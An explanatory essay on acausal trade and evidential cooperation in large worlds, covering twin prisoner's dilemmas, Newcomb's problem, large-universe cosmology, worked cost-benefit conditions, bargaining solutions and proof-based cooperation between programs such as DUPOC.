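# Acausal trade with distant civilizations, and whether conduct during a period of acute risk matters for it

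## What does it mean to coordinate with a civilization one can never contact?

Acausal coordination is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or signal each other. Each acts on what it can infer about the other's choices. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A few philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to civilizations too far apart to ever exchange a message, and to whoever might be running a simulation that contains our world. Their work is mostly working papers and forum posts, and nearly all of it builds on a puzzle about two people in separate rooms.

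### Two reasoners in separate rooms

The two people think almost exactly alike. Each must choose, once and without a word to the other, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about how much money she herself takes home. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gave the game these payoffs, in dollars, with the first player's share listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
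|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the second player cooperates, the first gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays better either way, but two defectors get only $1 each, while two cooperators get $3 each. But these two players know that they reason in nearly the same way.

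Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an act only by what it causes. A causal decision theorist in the first room reasons that nothing she does can affect the second, so the probability q that she gives to her twin cooperating is the same whichever way she chooses. Cooperating is worth 3q dollars and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is larger for every q. She therefore defects, and her twin does too, for the same reason.

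On evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what she should expect given that she performs it, so her estimate of the twin's choice depends on her own. If p is the probability that the two choose alike, the expected payoff in dollars is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, for defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, about 71%. For twins who match 99 times in 100, cooperating yields an expected $2.97 and defecting $1.04.

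The disagreement is about which probability to use when calculating expected value. Evidentialists use the conditional probability that the twin cooperates given that I do. Causalists use the probability that the twin would cooperate if I did, which my act doesn't affect because a wall separates our rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes the causal side and calls cooperating here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign about what happens in the other room but does nothing to improve it.

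Logical decision theories, a newer family of views, support cooperation for a different reason. They hold that an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. The twins run the same procedure, so one choice determines what both do, and neither has to consider outcomes in which they differ. The best-known of these theories comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents it as a more reliable way to get what one wants than either older theory. But as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, a functional decision theorist has to treat her twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own, and nobody has a formal theory of when one decision follows logically from another. The answer is obvious for exact copies but not for an alien.

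Philosophers have mostly debated these questions using a different case, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, yet people who take it alone usually get $1 million. In the late 1970s, David Lewis, along with Allan Gibbard and William Harper, observed that the twin dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's choice in the role of the prediction.

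Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), cites a survey in which about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Defenders of acausal coordination therefore start from a minority position in academic philosophy, though a respectable one.

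Updatelessness also matters for bargains between civilizations. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned her own situation, even if it turns out not to benefit her in that situation.

The usual illustration is a coin toss run by a perfect predictor. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

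A causal decision theorist can sometimes get similar results by committing herself in advance. Oesterheld imagines someone who learns in the morning that a being will copy her overnight and make the copies play a game like the twin dilemma the next day. She has a good causal reason to commit to cooperating before then, because the copies will inherit her commitment. This doesn't work with a civilization that already exists elsewhere, because its members are not copies of future humans and a promise made on Earth has no effect there. Cooperating with such a civilization generally requires a non-causal decision theory, or at least some willingness to act on one while unsure of it.

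### From twenty friends to a multiverse

In 1983 Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and columnist for *Scientific American*, sent a letter about the dilemma to twenty friends. He asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. That single choice would be played against all nineteen others at the payoffs in the table, so each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

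Hofstadter argued that if reason dictates a choice, it dictates the same choice to everyone, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Perfectly rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and they will choose to cooperate because each then receives $57 instead of $19. He called people who reason this way, and who count on one another to do so, superrational.

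Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over it but could not get past the thought that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Some of the cooperators had reasons that lent the theory little support. Charles Brenner, for example, didn't want to go down in print as a defector. The sample was tiny and the players knew their host, so the result is weak evidence of how people reason in general. But it does show how easily the key assumption fails, since twenty clever people who received the same letter did not think alike about it.

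The basic argument predates the column. The philosophers Lawrence Davis and Terence Horgan published versions of it in 1977 and 1981, but it long remained a curiosity. Gary Drescher gave it a section of *Good and Real* in 2006, as a possible ground for altruism between people. But the argument has little force on Earth, as Oesterheld concedes, because people usually know a good deal about one another, and that knowledge outweighs any evidence their own choice might give about what others will do. Drescher also discussed the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics in the same book, but didn't connect it to this argument.

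Oesterheld combined these ideas in 2017. There may be a great many agents too far away ever to observe, and humans know almost nothing about them except that some probably reason as humans do. One's own choice might therefore be among the best evidence available about what those agents choose. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and an *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) collects the work done on it since. CLR is the research group that hosts Oesterheld's paper, but ECL is no longer among its priorities.

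### Is the universe big enough?

Cooperating with other civilizations requires that they exist, and astronomers have found no sign of any. But astronomers can't see past a certain distance, because light from beyond it has not had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* argues that it would be an uncanny coincidence if everything that exists happened to fit inside that limit. The claim that the universe extends further is about as safe as any that cosmology makes about things nobody can see, but how much further is less certain.

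The least exotic proposal is that space is infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model at the time. If conditions elsewhere resemble those here, even a tiny chance of a civilization arising means that infinitely many exist. The visible part of space looks very nearly flat, which fits the proposal but cannot prove it, because no instrument can distinguish perfect flatness from a very slight curve. A slight curve of the right kind would make space finite but immense, and it may well still be large enough for acausal cooperation.

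Other theories propose additional universes rather than a larger version of this one. According to eternal inflation, new universes keep forming like bubbles, some with different particles and physical constants. Many cosmologists favour this theory, though it goes far beyond what they have observed. In cyclic models, a single universe repeatedly expands and collapses, so civilizations in different cycles are separated by time. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The equations of quantum mechanics are among the best tested in science, but physicists disagree about how to interpret them. Oesterheld reports tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accept many-worlds.

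He also mentions modal realism, the philosophical doctrine that every possible world exists just as ours does. Physicists seldom discuss it, and relying on it would be awkward, because if everything happens somewhere no matter what anyone does, no action seems better than any other.

Only one of the physical theories has to be right for the universe to contain many agents similar to us. Oesterheld argues that even someone who puts the odds of this at 50% has a reason to act as though it is true. One's decision matters far more if many similar agents exist elsewhere, so the large-universe case should weigh more heavily. This argument holds for people who want to do as much total good as possible, but for those who care about average welfare it favors the small-universe case, since one civilization can shift the average most when there are few others.

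If the universe is infinite and already contains infinite good and infinite bad, adding a little of either leaves the totals unchanged, so every act looks equally worthwhile. CLR's post on MSR acknowledges that it has no solution, but argues that the same problem affects every ethical theory that adds up consequences and so gives no special reason to reject MSR. That defence seems fair, though it leaves the problem unsolved.

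### Similarity and reciprocity

If there are enough other civilizations, cooperation with them might work in two ways. One is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere also cooperate. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) puts "influence" in quotation marks when describing this, since the other agents never observe the choice or its effects.

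Oesterheld gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a civilization cares only about reducing suffering and has already eliminated nearly all of it. It can use its remaining resources to do either 1 more unit of good by its own standards or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. A distant civilization that loves art has filled its world with interesting things but neglected a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two reason in the same way about such situations, each can take its own choice to help the other as grounds to expect help in return, and both end up with more of what they want.

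The example depends on partners who think alike but want different things, since they would have little to exchange if they wanted the same things. CLR's post argues that this combination is natural enough, because an agent who gets apples for pressing a button faces the same decision as one who gets money for it, provided each cares equally about its reward. This is one of the points critics dispute most strongly. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that an agent's choices are much stronger evidence about agents who share its values than about those who don't.

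In acausal trade, each side acts for the other because it predicts that the other does the same in return. Suppose two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human in nearly every field, exist in separate universes. One wants forests and the other wants cathedrals. Each can work out in detail how the other makes decisions, perhaps by reasoning through its source code, and each adopts the rule of building what the other wants if and only if it predicts that the other will reciprocate. They need not be similar at all, but they do need very good models of each other and a way to escape the loop in which each waits for the other's decision.

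In acausal trade, a civilization that refuses to help a partner loses that partner's help. In ECL, a civilization may do well to help one that can never return the favour, because a third civilization, reasoning the same way about whom to help, may be able to help it. Oesterheld considers the distinction somewhat blurry and treats cooperation by similarity as a special case of acausal trade, in which similarity replaces detailed modelling of the partner. Because ECL doesn't need that modelling, he thinks present-day humans could take part in it, while writers on acausal trade usually have superintelligent AIs in mind.

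### Who would want this?

Acausal cooperation has no value to an agent that cares only about its own surroundings, because the benefits occur in places the agent will never see. It appeals to agents with universe-wide values, meaning those who care about what happens everywhere, including places they can never reach. Oesterheld illustrates this with the Namuhs, an imaginary species in another universe who are expert decision theorists and care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here could do anything for them, however closely their reasoning matched ours.

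Actual humans fall somewhere in between. Most would pull a drowning child from a nearby pond but give rather little to strangers abroad, which suggests that their concern for others weakens with distance. It need not disappear, though. Someone who thinks torture is bad wherever it happens already has values of the required kind, even if she has never thought of applying them to another galaxy. To benefit distant agents, she or her descendants must also be able to form some idea of what those agents want, and to provide it while giving up little enough that everyone gains when everyone takes part.

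People with purely local concerns might have one other reason to be interested. If our world is a simulation, whoever runs it can change what happens inside it, so cooperating with them could bring local benefits.

### The acute risk period

If humanity could be sure of having descendants, it could leave all of this to them. The acute risk period is the time during which a civilization could destroy itself or permanently lose control of its future, here mainly through advanced AI. Writers on this subject worry most about misaligned AI, which is AI whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it. A civilization that got through this period safely could expect to have superintelligent advisers and as much time as it needed to work out the decision theory.

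Writers disagree about whether a civilization needs to act on acausal trade before it is out of danger. Some hold that its conduct while its survival is in doubt can show that it would be a good trading partner, or that certain bargains are open only to those who commit before they know how things will turn out. On this view, a civilization that waits may survive but miss the best terms, or may hand its future to an AI that never considers such bargains. Opponents reply that a civilization that survives can take up these questions later with far better minds, and that worrying about them now gains it nothing if it does not survive. They add that time spent on hypothetical distant partners is taken from the work of surviving.

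## When is our choice evidence about what distant civilizations choose?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds depends on the claim that our deciding to help civilizations with other values is evidence that some of them help us. Nobody can observe this connection. Oesterheld gave the first full argument for it, and later writers have mostly tried to make the argument's steps precise or to find the weak one.

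### The argument in steps

Oesterheld argues that if many distant agents reason much as we do, some of them will have noticed that they are in a version of Hofstadter's game with everyone else who has noticed it. Each can devote all its resources to its own values, or follow a rule of helping other values whenever that benefits them much more than it sets back its own. If we adopt the rule, we should expect more of the others to adopt it than if we don't. As with the suffering reducers and art lovers described earlier, the help we can then expect is worth more to us than what we give up.

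Oesterheld requires agents who take part to have universe-wide values and to be able to understand and help one another without giving up too much. They must also care about the state of the world, not just about their own actions or state of mind.

Trying to get a better deal than mutual cooperation fails if the other players reason the same way. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who thinks his reasoning settles what everyone does, and so adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the other players have no interest in favouring Dennis. If they reason as he does, each will make an exception for herself, so his choice of this rule is evidence that everyone else is defecting. Pretending to cooperate also fails, because nobody on the other side can see the pretence, and a decision to fake cooperation is evidence that others are faking it too.

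### What cooperation costs and what it brings

Suppose first that there is only one other civilization and that it has different values. A civilization that defects produces h units of value by its own standards and nothing for the other. One that cooperates produces g units for itself and z units for the other. If we cooperate, we produce h − g fewer units for ourselves, but we raise the probability that the other civilization cooperates by r, which is the probability that it cooperates given that we do, minus the probability that it cooperates given that we don't. Cooperating is better by our values if r × z is greater than h − g.

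As an invented example, let h = 10, g = 7 and z = 6. We give up 3 units by cooperating and can gain 6, so cooperating is worthwhile only if r is above 0.5. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* derives the same threshold for two players who only suspect that their decisions are linked. In one of Oesterheld's examples, each player is 80% likely to do what the other does, so r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which would be just enough here.

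With many civilizations, cooperation has a second downside, because some of them share our values. Such a civilization produces 10 units of what we want if it defects but only 7 if it cooperates, because it then uses the rest of its resources to benefit others. So if our cooperation is evidence that like-minded civilizations also cooperate, that part of the evidence is bad news for us.

Let n_same be the number of civilizations that share our values and n_other the number that don't, and let r_same and r_other be the amounts by which our cooperating raises the probability that a civilization of each kind cooperates. We should then expect n_same × r_same more cooperators among the like-minded, each of which costs our values h − g, and n_other × r_other more among the rest, each of which brings us z. Cooperation pays if

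n_other × r_other × z > n_same × r_same × (h − g).

Strictly, our own sacrifice adds one more h − g to the right-hand side, but this hardly matters when the numbers are large. If the two kinds of civilization are equally common, we can compare one of each:

| r_same | r_other | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does cooperating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Yes |
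| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | Yes |

Both influences are a tenth as large in the last row as in the first, but the result is the same because it depends on the ratio between them. With these payoffs, our choice has to give us at least half as much evidence about civilizations with other values as about those that share ours.

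Chi and Aldred make the same point with a larger model. They imagine a million agents, of whom 10,000, including us, share our values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values (defect) or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million (cooperate). Our choice makes each like-minded agent 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. Defecting then directs about $21 to our values, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who also defect. Cooperating directs about $30 to our values, nearly all of it from agents with other values who also cooperate. The result is sensitive to the inputs; for example, defecting would direct more money to our values if our influence on the agents with other values were below about 0.07 points.

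Help can keep its value even when cooperators spread it over a huge number of value systems, as another of Oesterheld's calculations shows. Suppose n agents always choose alike, and each cooperator helps k of them at random. If all n cooperate, each has a k/n chance of helping us, so we can expect help from k of them. We therefore expect to receive help as often as we give it, however large n is.

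### Do agents with other values decide as we do?

Chi and Aldred describe the ratio of the two influences as "highly contested". The case for a high ratio begins with the observation that agents can use the same decision theory, such as evidential decision theory, to pursue any goals. Oesterheld points out that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter to decisions, yet have quite different values. Chi and Aldred add that successful agents probably come to reason in similarly effective ways, whatever their goals.

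A civilization elsewhere will also have different options from ours, and nothing will mark which of them counts as cooperating. Chi and Aldred address this by describing the choice more abstractly. In one of their examples, three agents with nearly identical minds face different choices. One of them has to decide whether to clap her hands, which costs her money and benefits another agent. If each agent thinks of the choice as one between keeping money and giving it, they all face the same decision. Civilizations might likewise all ask whether to commit to helping others who make the same commitment, and leave the details for later.

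Sceptics think the connection is more fragile than this. Two agents might accept the same decision theory and still reach different conclusions about ECL because their circumstances differ, or because one was in a more cautious mood when it considered the question. The history that gave an agent its values probably also shaped how it makes decisions. If only near-copies of us are similar enough, our choice is evidence mainly about agents who already want what we want, and r_other is close to zero. Chi and Aldred knew of no public critique of ECL in 2024, but in 2025 DiGiovanni published one that raises this doubt.

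Oesterheld shows that values and decision procedures can vary independently, but the condition requires them to be independent enough in practice among agents nobody has met. There is no data on this. Chi thinks the ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. That guess and its opposite both seem defensible.

### Evidence only about those who think about ECL

A standard objection to evidential decision theory limits ECL in another way. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene, so everyone should chew it. But chewing is a sign of having the gene, so an evidentialist seems bound to refuse gum, which is absurd.

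One of Oesterheld's replies is that the gene presumably works by giving people a craving. Someone who reads the study and calculates what to do isn't acting on a craving, so her decision is little or no evidence about her genes. More generally, doing something purely for a certain reason is no evidence about the behavior of people who have never considered that reason or don't care about it.

This defends evidential reasoning but somewhat weakens the case for ECL. If we help distant civilizations because of an argument about correlated decisions, our choice is evidence only about civilizations that take such arguments seriously. A gift made out of kindness might be evidence of generosity elsewhere, since kind people everywhere may tend to give, but a calculated gift is a different kind of act and doesn't provide that evidence. The numbers in the condition should therefore include only civilizations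 that reason about ECL, which may be a tiny minority. This reduces both sides of the condition, so it need not change the conclusion, but it does reduce how much is at stake.

### Small influences on many agents

To allow for this, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no connection with our decision. If the rest still number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

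Critics may object that this looks like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the value of keeping it. Most people think any reasoning that leads to handing it over must be flawed.

Oesterheld replies by imagining a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box will almost always contain between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. In the same way, if we have a small, independent chance of influencing each of a billion agents, we very likely influence a great many of them, whereas in Pascal's mugging you will almost certainly get nothing.

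Now imagine a box in which there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the balls are blue, and otherwise none are. The average number of blue balls is the same as before, but there are almost always none. Our influence over distant agents is partly like this, because some of our uncertainty about it applies to all of them at once. If causal decision theory is correct, or if agents with other values never reason as we do, our choice gives us no reason to expect help from any of them.

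Suppose r_other is equally likely to be 0.6 or zero. Its average is 0.3, so with the payoffs used earlier we gain on average from cooperating, but there is an even chance that we lose 1.5 units for each like-minded civilization and get nothing in return. This is an ordinary gamble, but it would be hard to distinguish from the mugging if the chance that r_other was above zero were one in a million. So the reply works for people who find the premises of ECL fairly plausible, but not for those who consider them only because so much would be at stake if they were true.

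Our choice might also be negatively correlated with some agents' choices, so that they defect if we cooperate. Oesterheld doubts that this is common, since an algorithm that reasons as we do and then reverses its conclusion makes little evolutionary sense. Strong negative correlation also can't hold between every pair of agents in a large group, although strong positive correlation can. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

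### Betting on evidential decision theory

Someone who accepts causal decision theory may not care about r_same or r_other, since she believes neither gives her a reason to act. If she also accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, Oesterheld offers her a weaker version of ECL, limited to her own future near-copies. These will keep appearing in new branches of the world and inherit any commitment she makes today, like the copies made overnight in the earlier example.

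In 2021, William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and colleagues proposed a more ambitious argument, the evidentialist's wager. Most people should be at least a little unsure which decision theory is right. They argue that someone who is unsure should weight the stakes under each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be right. In a large universe, the stakes are far higher under evidential decision theory, because it also counts her choice as evidence about what everyone who decides similarly will do. Even a small credence in evidential decision theory can therefore determine what she should do.

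Suppose there are a million civilizations of each kind, with r_same = 0.5, r_other = 0.3 and the payoffs used earlier. Cooperating loses 3 units by causal standards but gains about 300,000 by evidential standards. It therefore has the higher expected value for anyone who thinks there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that evidential decision theory is right.

The wager requires a unit of value to mean the same thing under both theories, and it favours whichever theory has the highest stakes, however implausible that theory is. A person who is almost certain of causal decision theory can fairly object that this is another case of Pascal's mugging. The wager also gives no reason to think that evidential decision theory recommends cooperation. If r_other were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the same multiplication would turn a trivial loss into an enormous one, and the wager would favour defecting.

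### Cluelessness and infinity

If the universe is large and our choices are evidence about what happens throughout it, they may be evidence about many things we have never thought of, some of which could be very bad. Philosophers call us clueless when we cannot tell whether an act's overall effects are good or bad, and one could argue that we are clueless about whether cooperating is good.

Defenders of ECL reply that everyone has this problem. If our choices have acausal significance, then so does the choice to work on farm animal welfare, even if we ignore it. We could avoid the problem by assuming that the universe is small and that only causes matter, but a policy of believing whatever makes decisions manageable would have strange results elsewhere. The reply shows that ECL is no worse off than other long-range projects. But it gives no positive reason to trust our estimates of r_same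 and r_other, so it won't do much to reassure someone who thinks we are clueless about most things.

The condition compares n_same with n_other, but if the universe is infinite, both are probably infinite, and their relative size depends on how we count. We could count within a finite region and see how the proportions change as it grows, give some locations less weight than others, or use number systems in which one infinite quantity can be larger than another. Each method makes the comparison possible, but none is fully satisfactory. Oesterheld expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case.

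### When cooperation is feasible and who gets what

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, built the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL. The players are civilizations that can't interact. Each has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and is uncertain about the others' types. The model assumes that there are finitely many players, that they follow evidential decision theory, and that each makes a single decision and can bind itself to it. It also assumes that the value a player receives is the sum of what each civilization contributes. This fits someone who wants to maximize total happiness but doesn't fit someone who cares about the average.

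Treutlein finds that a type benefits from a compromise when its expected gains from the other types outweigh its expected losses from players of its own type who compromise. This is the earlier condition with probabilities in place of numbers of civilizations. A player who is certain that everyone else shares its values has nothing to gain from compromising.

An example shows why cooperation is more worthwhile when there are many other civilizations. Each civilization has one of two equally likely types of values, and all of them make the same choice. A defector produces 3 units for its own values and none for the other type's, while a cooperator produces 2 for each. If there is only one other civilization, cooperating yields an expected 4 units for our values and defecting yields 4.5. If there are ten others, cooperating yields 22 and defecting yields 18. We give up 1 unit at home in both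 cases, but that is a much smaller share of the total when there are ten others.

The gains also depend on how likely each side thinks it is that others have different values. As that probability falls, the gains fall roughly with its square if resources have moderately diminishing returns, because each side expects less help and so is willing to give less. The gains fall more slowly if the first few resources spent on a goal achieve far more than later ones.

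None of this proves that civilizations will cooperate. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which every act a player might choose is the best one given what she should expect if she chooses it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be dependency equilibria. Any definite plan that leaves everyone at least as well off as if they all pursued only their own values is also one. The model leaves open what makes decisions depend on one another, which is the main point in dispute.

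Treutlein's clearest result about the terms of cooperation is that all cooperators should give the same relative weights to everyone's values. Suppose that one civilization can give up 1 unit of art to relieve 3 units of suffering, while another can give up 2 units of relief to make 2 units of art. If both do so, the universe gains 1 unit of art and 1 unit of relief. Such swaps are possible whenever civilizations trade off one value against another at different rates, and under some technical assumptions they run out only when everyone uses the same weights.

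Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld suggested rescaling each party's values so that they all vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes, and then maximizing the sum. Treutlein gives a two-player example in which both players get 0 without an agreement. Oesterheld's method gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second would have no reason to take part.

Treutlein instead favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains compared with no agreement. Suppose Alice's civilization has 10 units of resources and Bob's has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of value for every unit of resources that either of them spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so he benefits when both civilizations spend a little on them. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 units of value and Bob about 3.2. Under the Nash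 solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units of resources on Bob's goals and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers. Alice then gets 11.3 units of value and Bob about 3.8.

Distant civilizations can't discuss which bargaining solution to use, so each has to pick one that the others are likely to pick. The Nash bargaining solution is simple, and economists have derived it from several sets of plausible principles, so Treutlein thinks aliens might find it too. But it can be unstable, because some groups of civilizations may do better by cooperating only among themselves. It also depends on what would happen without an agreement, and it is unclear what counts as "without an agreement" for civilizations that never negotiate.

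### When influence runs in one direction

So far, each civilization's choice has been evidence about the other's. Helping need not be mutual. In Oesterheld's donation ladder game, players stand in a long line without knowing their positions. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the person who helped her, but a player who gives has reason to think that the player before her also gave, so she expects to receive $5 rather than keep $2.

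Influence can also be one-way. If two agents share the same information and Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, then Bob's must also be evidence about Alice's. But if Bob has already worked out what Alice will do, his choice gives him no new evidence about hers, even though her choice may still give her evidence about his. He can't make it more likely that she helps him, so he seems to have no reason to help her.

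Bob may have a reason to help Alice if his choice is evidence about a third agent, Charlie, who has worked out what Bob will do. If Bob follows the rule "help anyone whose choice is evidence about your own", he helps Alice, and he has reason to expect that Charlie will follow it too and help him. With the payoffs used earlier, Bob gives up 3 units for a chance at 6, so he gains on average if following the rule makes Charlie's help more than 50 percentage points more likely. A rule of helping people further along the chain wouldn't benefit him, because Charlie would then help someone else.

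The last agent in the chain influences nobody, so she has no reason to follow the rule unless she is updateless, meaning that she keeps to the policy that looked best before she knew her position. If she defects and the agent before her can foresee it, he has no reason to follow the rule either, and cooperation may unravel all the way back to Alice. Cooperation can survive if the agents don't know their positions, or if the chain has no end.

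## Can two civilizations strike a bargain by predicting each other?

Acausal trade requires each party to predict the other well enough to help only if the other would help in return. Unlike in evidential cooperation, the parties don't have to reason alike.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a simple example in *Acausal trade barriers* (2015). Two AIs cannot affect each other. Clippy values only paperclips, and Stapley values only staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. Each ends up with ten items it wants if they both work for each other, but only one if they both work for themselves.

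To trade, each AI adopts a conditional policy. Clippy's is "I make ten staples if you would make ten paperclips for me, and otherwise I make one paperclip", and Stapley's is the same with the items swapped. Each policy depends on what the other AI would do, because neither will ever see the other's choice. The policies must also be genuinely conditional, because if Clippy would make staples whatever Stapley did, Stapley would do best to take the ten staples and make an eleventh for itself.

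### What each side has to know

Armstrong makes the two AIs identical apart from their goals and locations, so their similarity alone could let them cooperate. Without that assumption, Clippy needs some idea of what Stapley wants, and some reason to think that Stapley exists and that Stapley's conduct depends on Clippy's.

Clippy doesn't need to be certain of any of this. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, suggests that a superintelligence would expect others to exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. It could then estimate how common various goals are and divide its favours among possible partners accordingly. To predict their conduct, it might deduce their source code, simulate them, or work out the best strategy for a powerful agent with a given goal. As in ordinary trade, the weaker side must also be able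 to do something that the stronger side values enough to give something in return.

Clippy couldn't cheat a good enough predictor by adopting the policy and then making paperclips anyway at the last moment. The predictor would foresee the change of mind and treat Clippy as an agent that doesn't cooperate. But a partner that could predict Clippy's stated policy and not its last-minute reversals would lose out.

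### How prediction can avoid an infinite regress

Suppose Clippy and Stapley each simulate the other to find out what it will do. Clippy's simulation of Stapley must then contain a simulation of Clippy, which contains another of Stapley, and so on without end, so neither ever reaches a decision.

Computer scientists have found several ways around this for programs that can read each other's code. The simplest is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, but one extra space in the code is enough to prevent cooperation. Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If that probability is 5%, the simulations go about 20 levels deep on average before one program cooperates without simulating the other, and every level above then copies it.

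A third method replaces simulation with proof. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that cooperate with a wide range of opponents and never cooperate with one that defects. These idealised programs had unlimited computing time, but Critch (2016) showed that programs with limited computing power can do much the same.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a short version of such a program, called DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It plays a prisoner's dilemma as follows:

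1. It reads the opponent's source code.
2. It goes through every string of up to k characters, checking whether any of them is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC(k).
3. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates. If it runs out of strings, it defects.

The limit k must be large enough. DUPOC(10) defects even against a program that always cooperates, because even the obvious proof that the program will cooperate is longer than 10 characters. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is ample. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit DUPOC at any limit, because DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent does too.

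If k is large enough, DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. This is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both to fail to find a proof and defect.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove the statement "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S. Let S be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". It follows from the code that if a short enough proof of S exists, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof, which might be too long for the program to find. Critch proved a version for limited reasoners, in which the proof fits within k characters once k is large enough. Both programs find this proof and cooperate without having to simulate each other.

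The same reasoning shows that two copies of CUPOD(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defect against each other when k is large. CUPOD(k) defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. If a short enough proof exists that CUPOD(k) defects against its copy, the program will find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists when k is large. Knowing that both programs cooperate by default and can read each other's code is therefore not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

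Critch proved that two programs can cooperate in this way even if they are written differently. This matters because two civilizations are very unlikely to have written the same code.

Payor's lemma, a related result, has a short proof. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) applies it to a group whose members may all cooperate. The group counts as trustworthy if a proof that everyone cooperates would lead everyone to cooperate. The members are also assumed to cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy.

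1. If everyone cooperates, the group is automatically trustworthy. So a proof that everyone cooperates also yields a proof that the group is trustworthy.
2. By assumption, a proof that the group is trustworthy leads everyone to cooperate. So a proof that everyone cooperates leads everyone to cooperate, which is the definition of trustworthy.
3. The first two steps have proved that the group is trustworthy. The members can follow this proof themselves, so they all cooperate.

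*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) estimates that this approach is about three times as efficient as the older one, judging by the length and complexity of the proofs.

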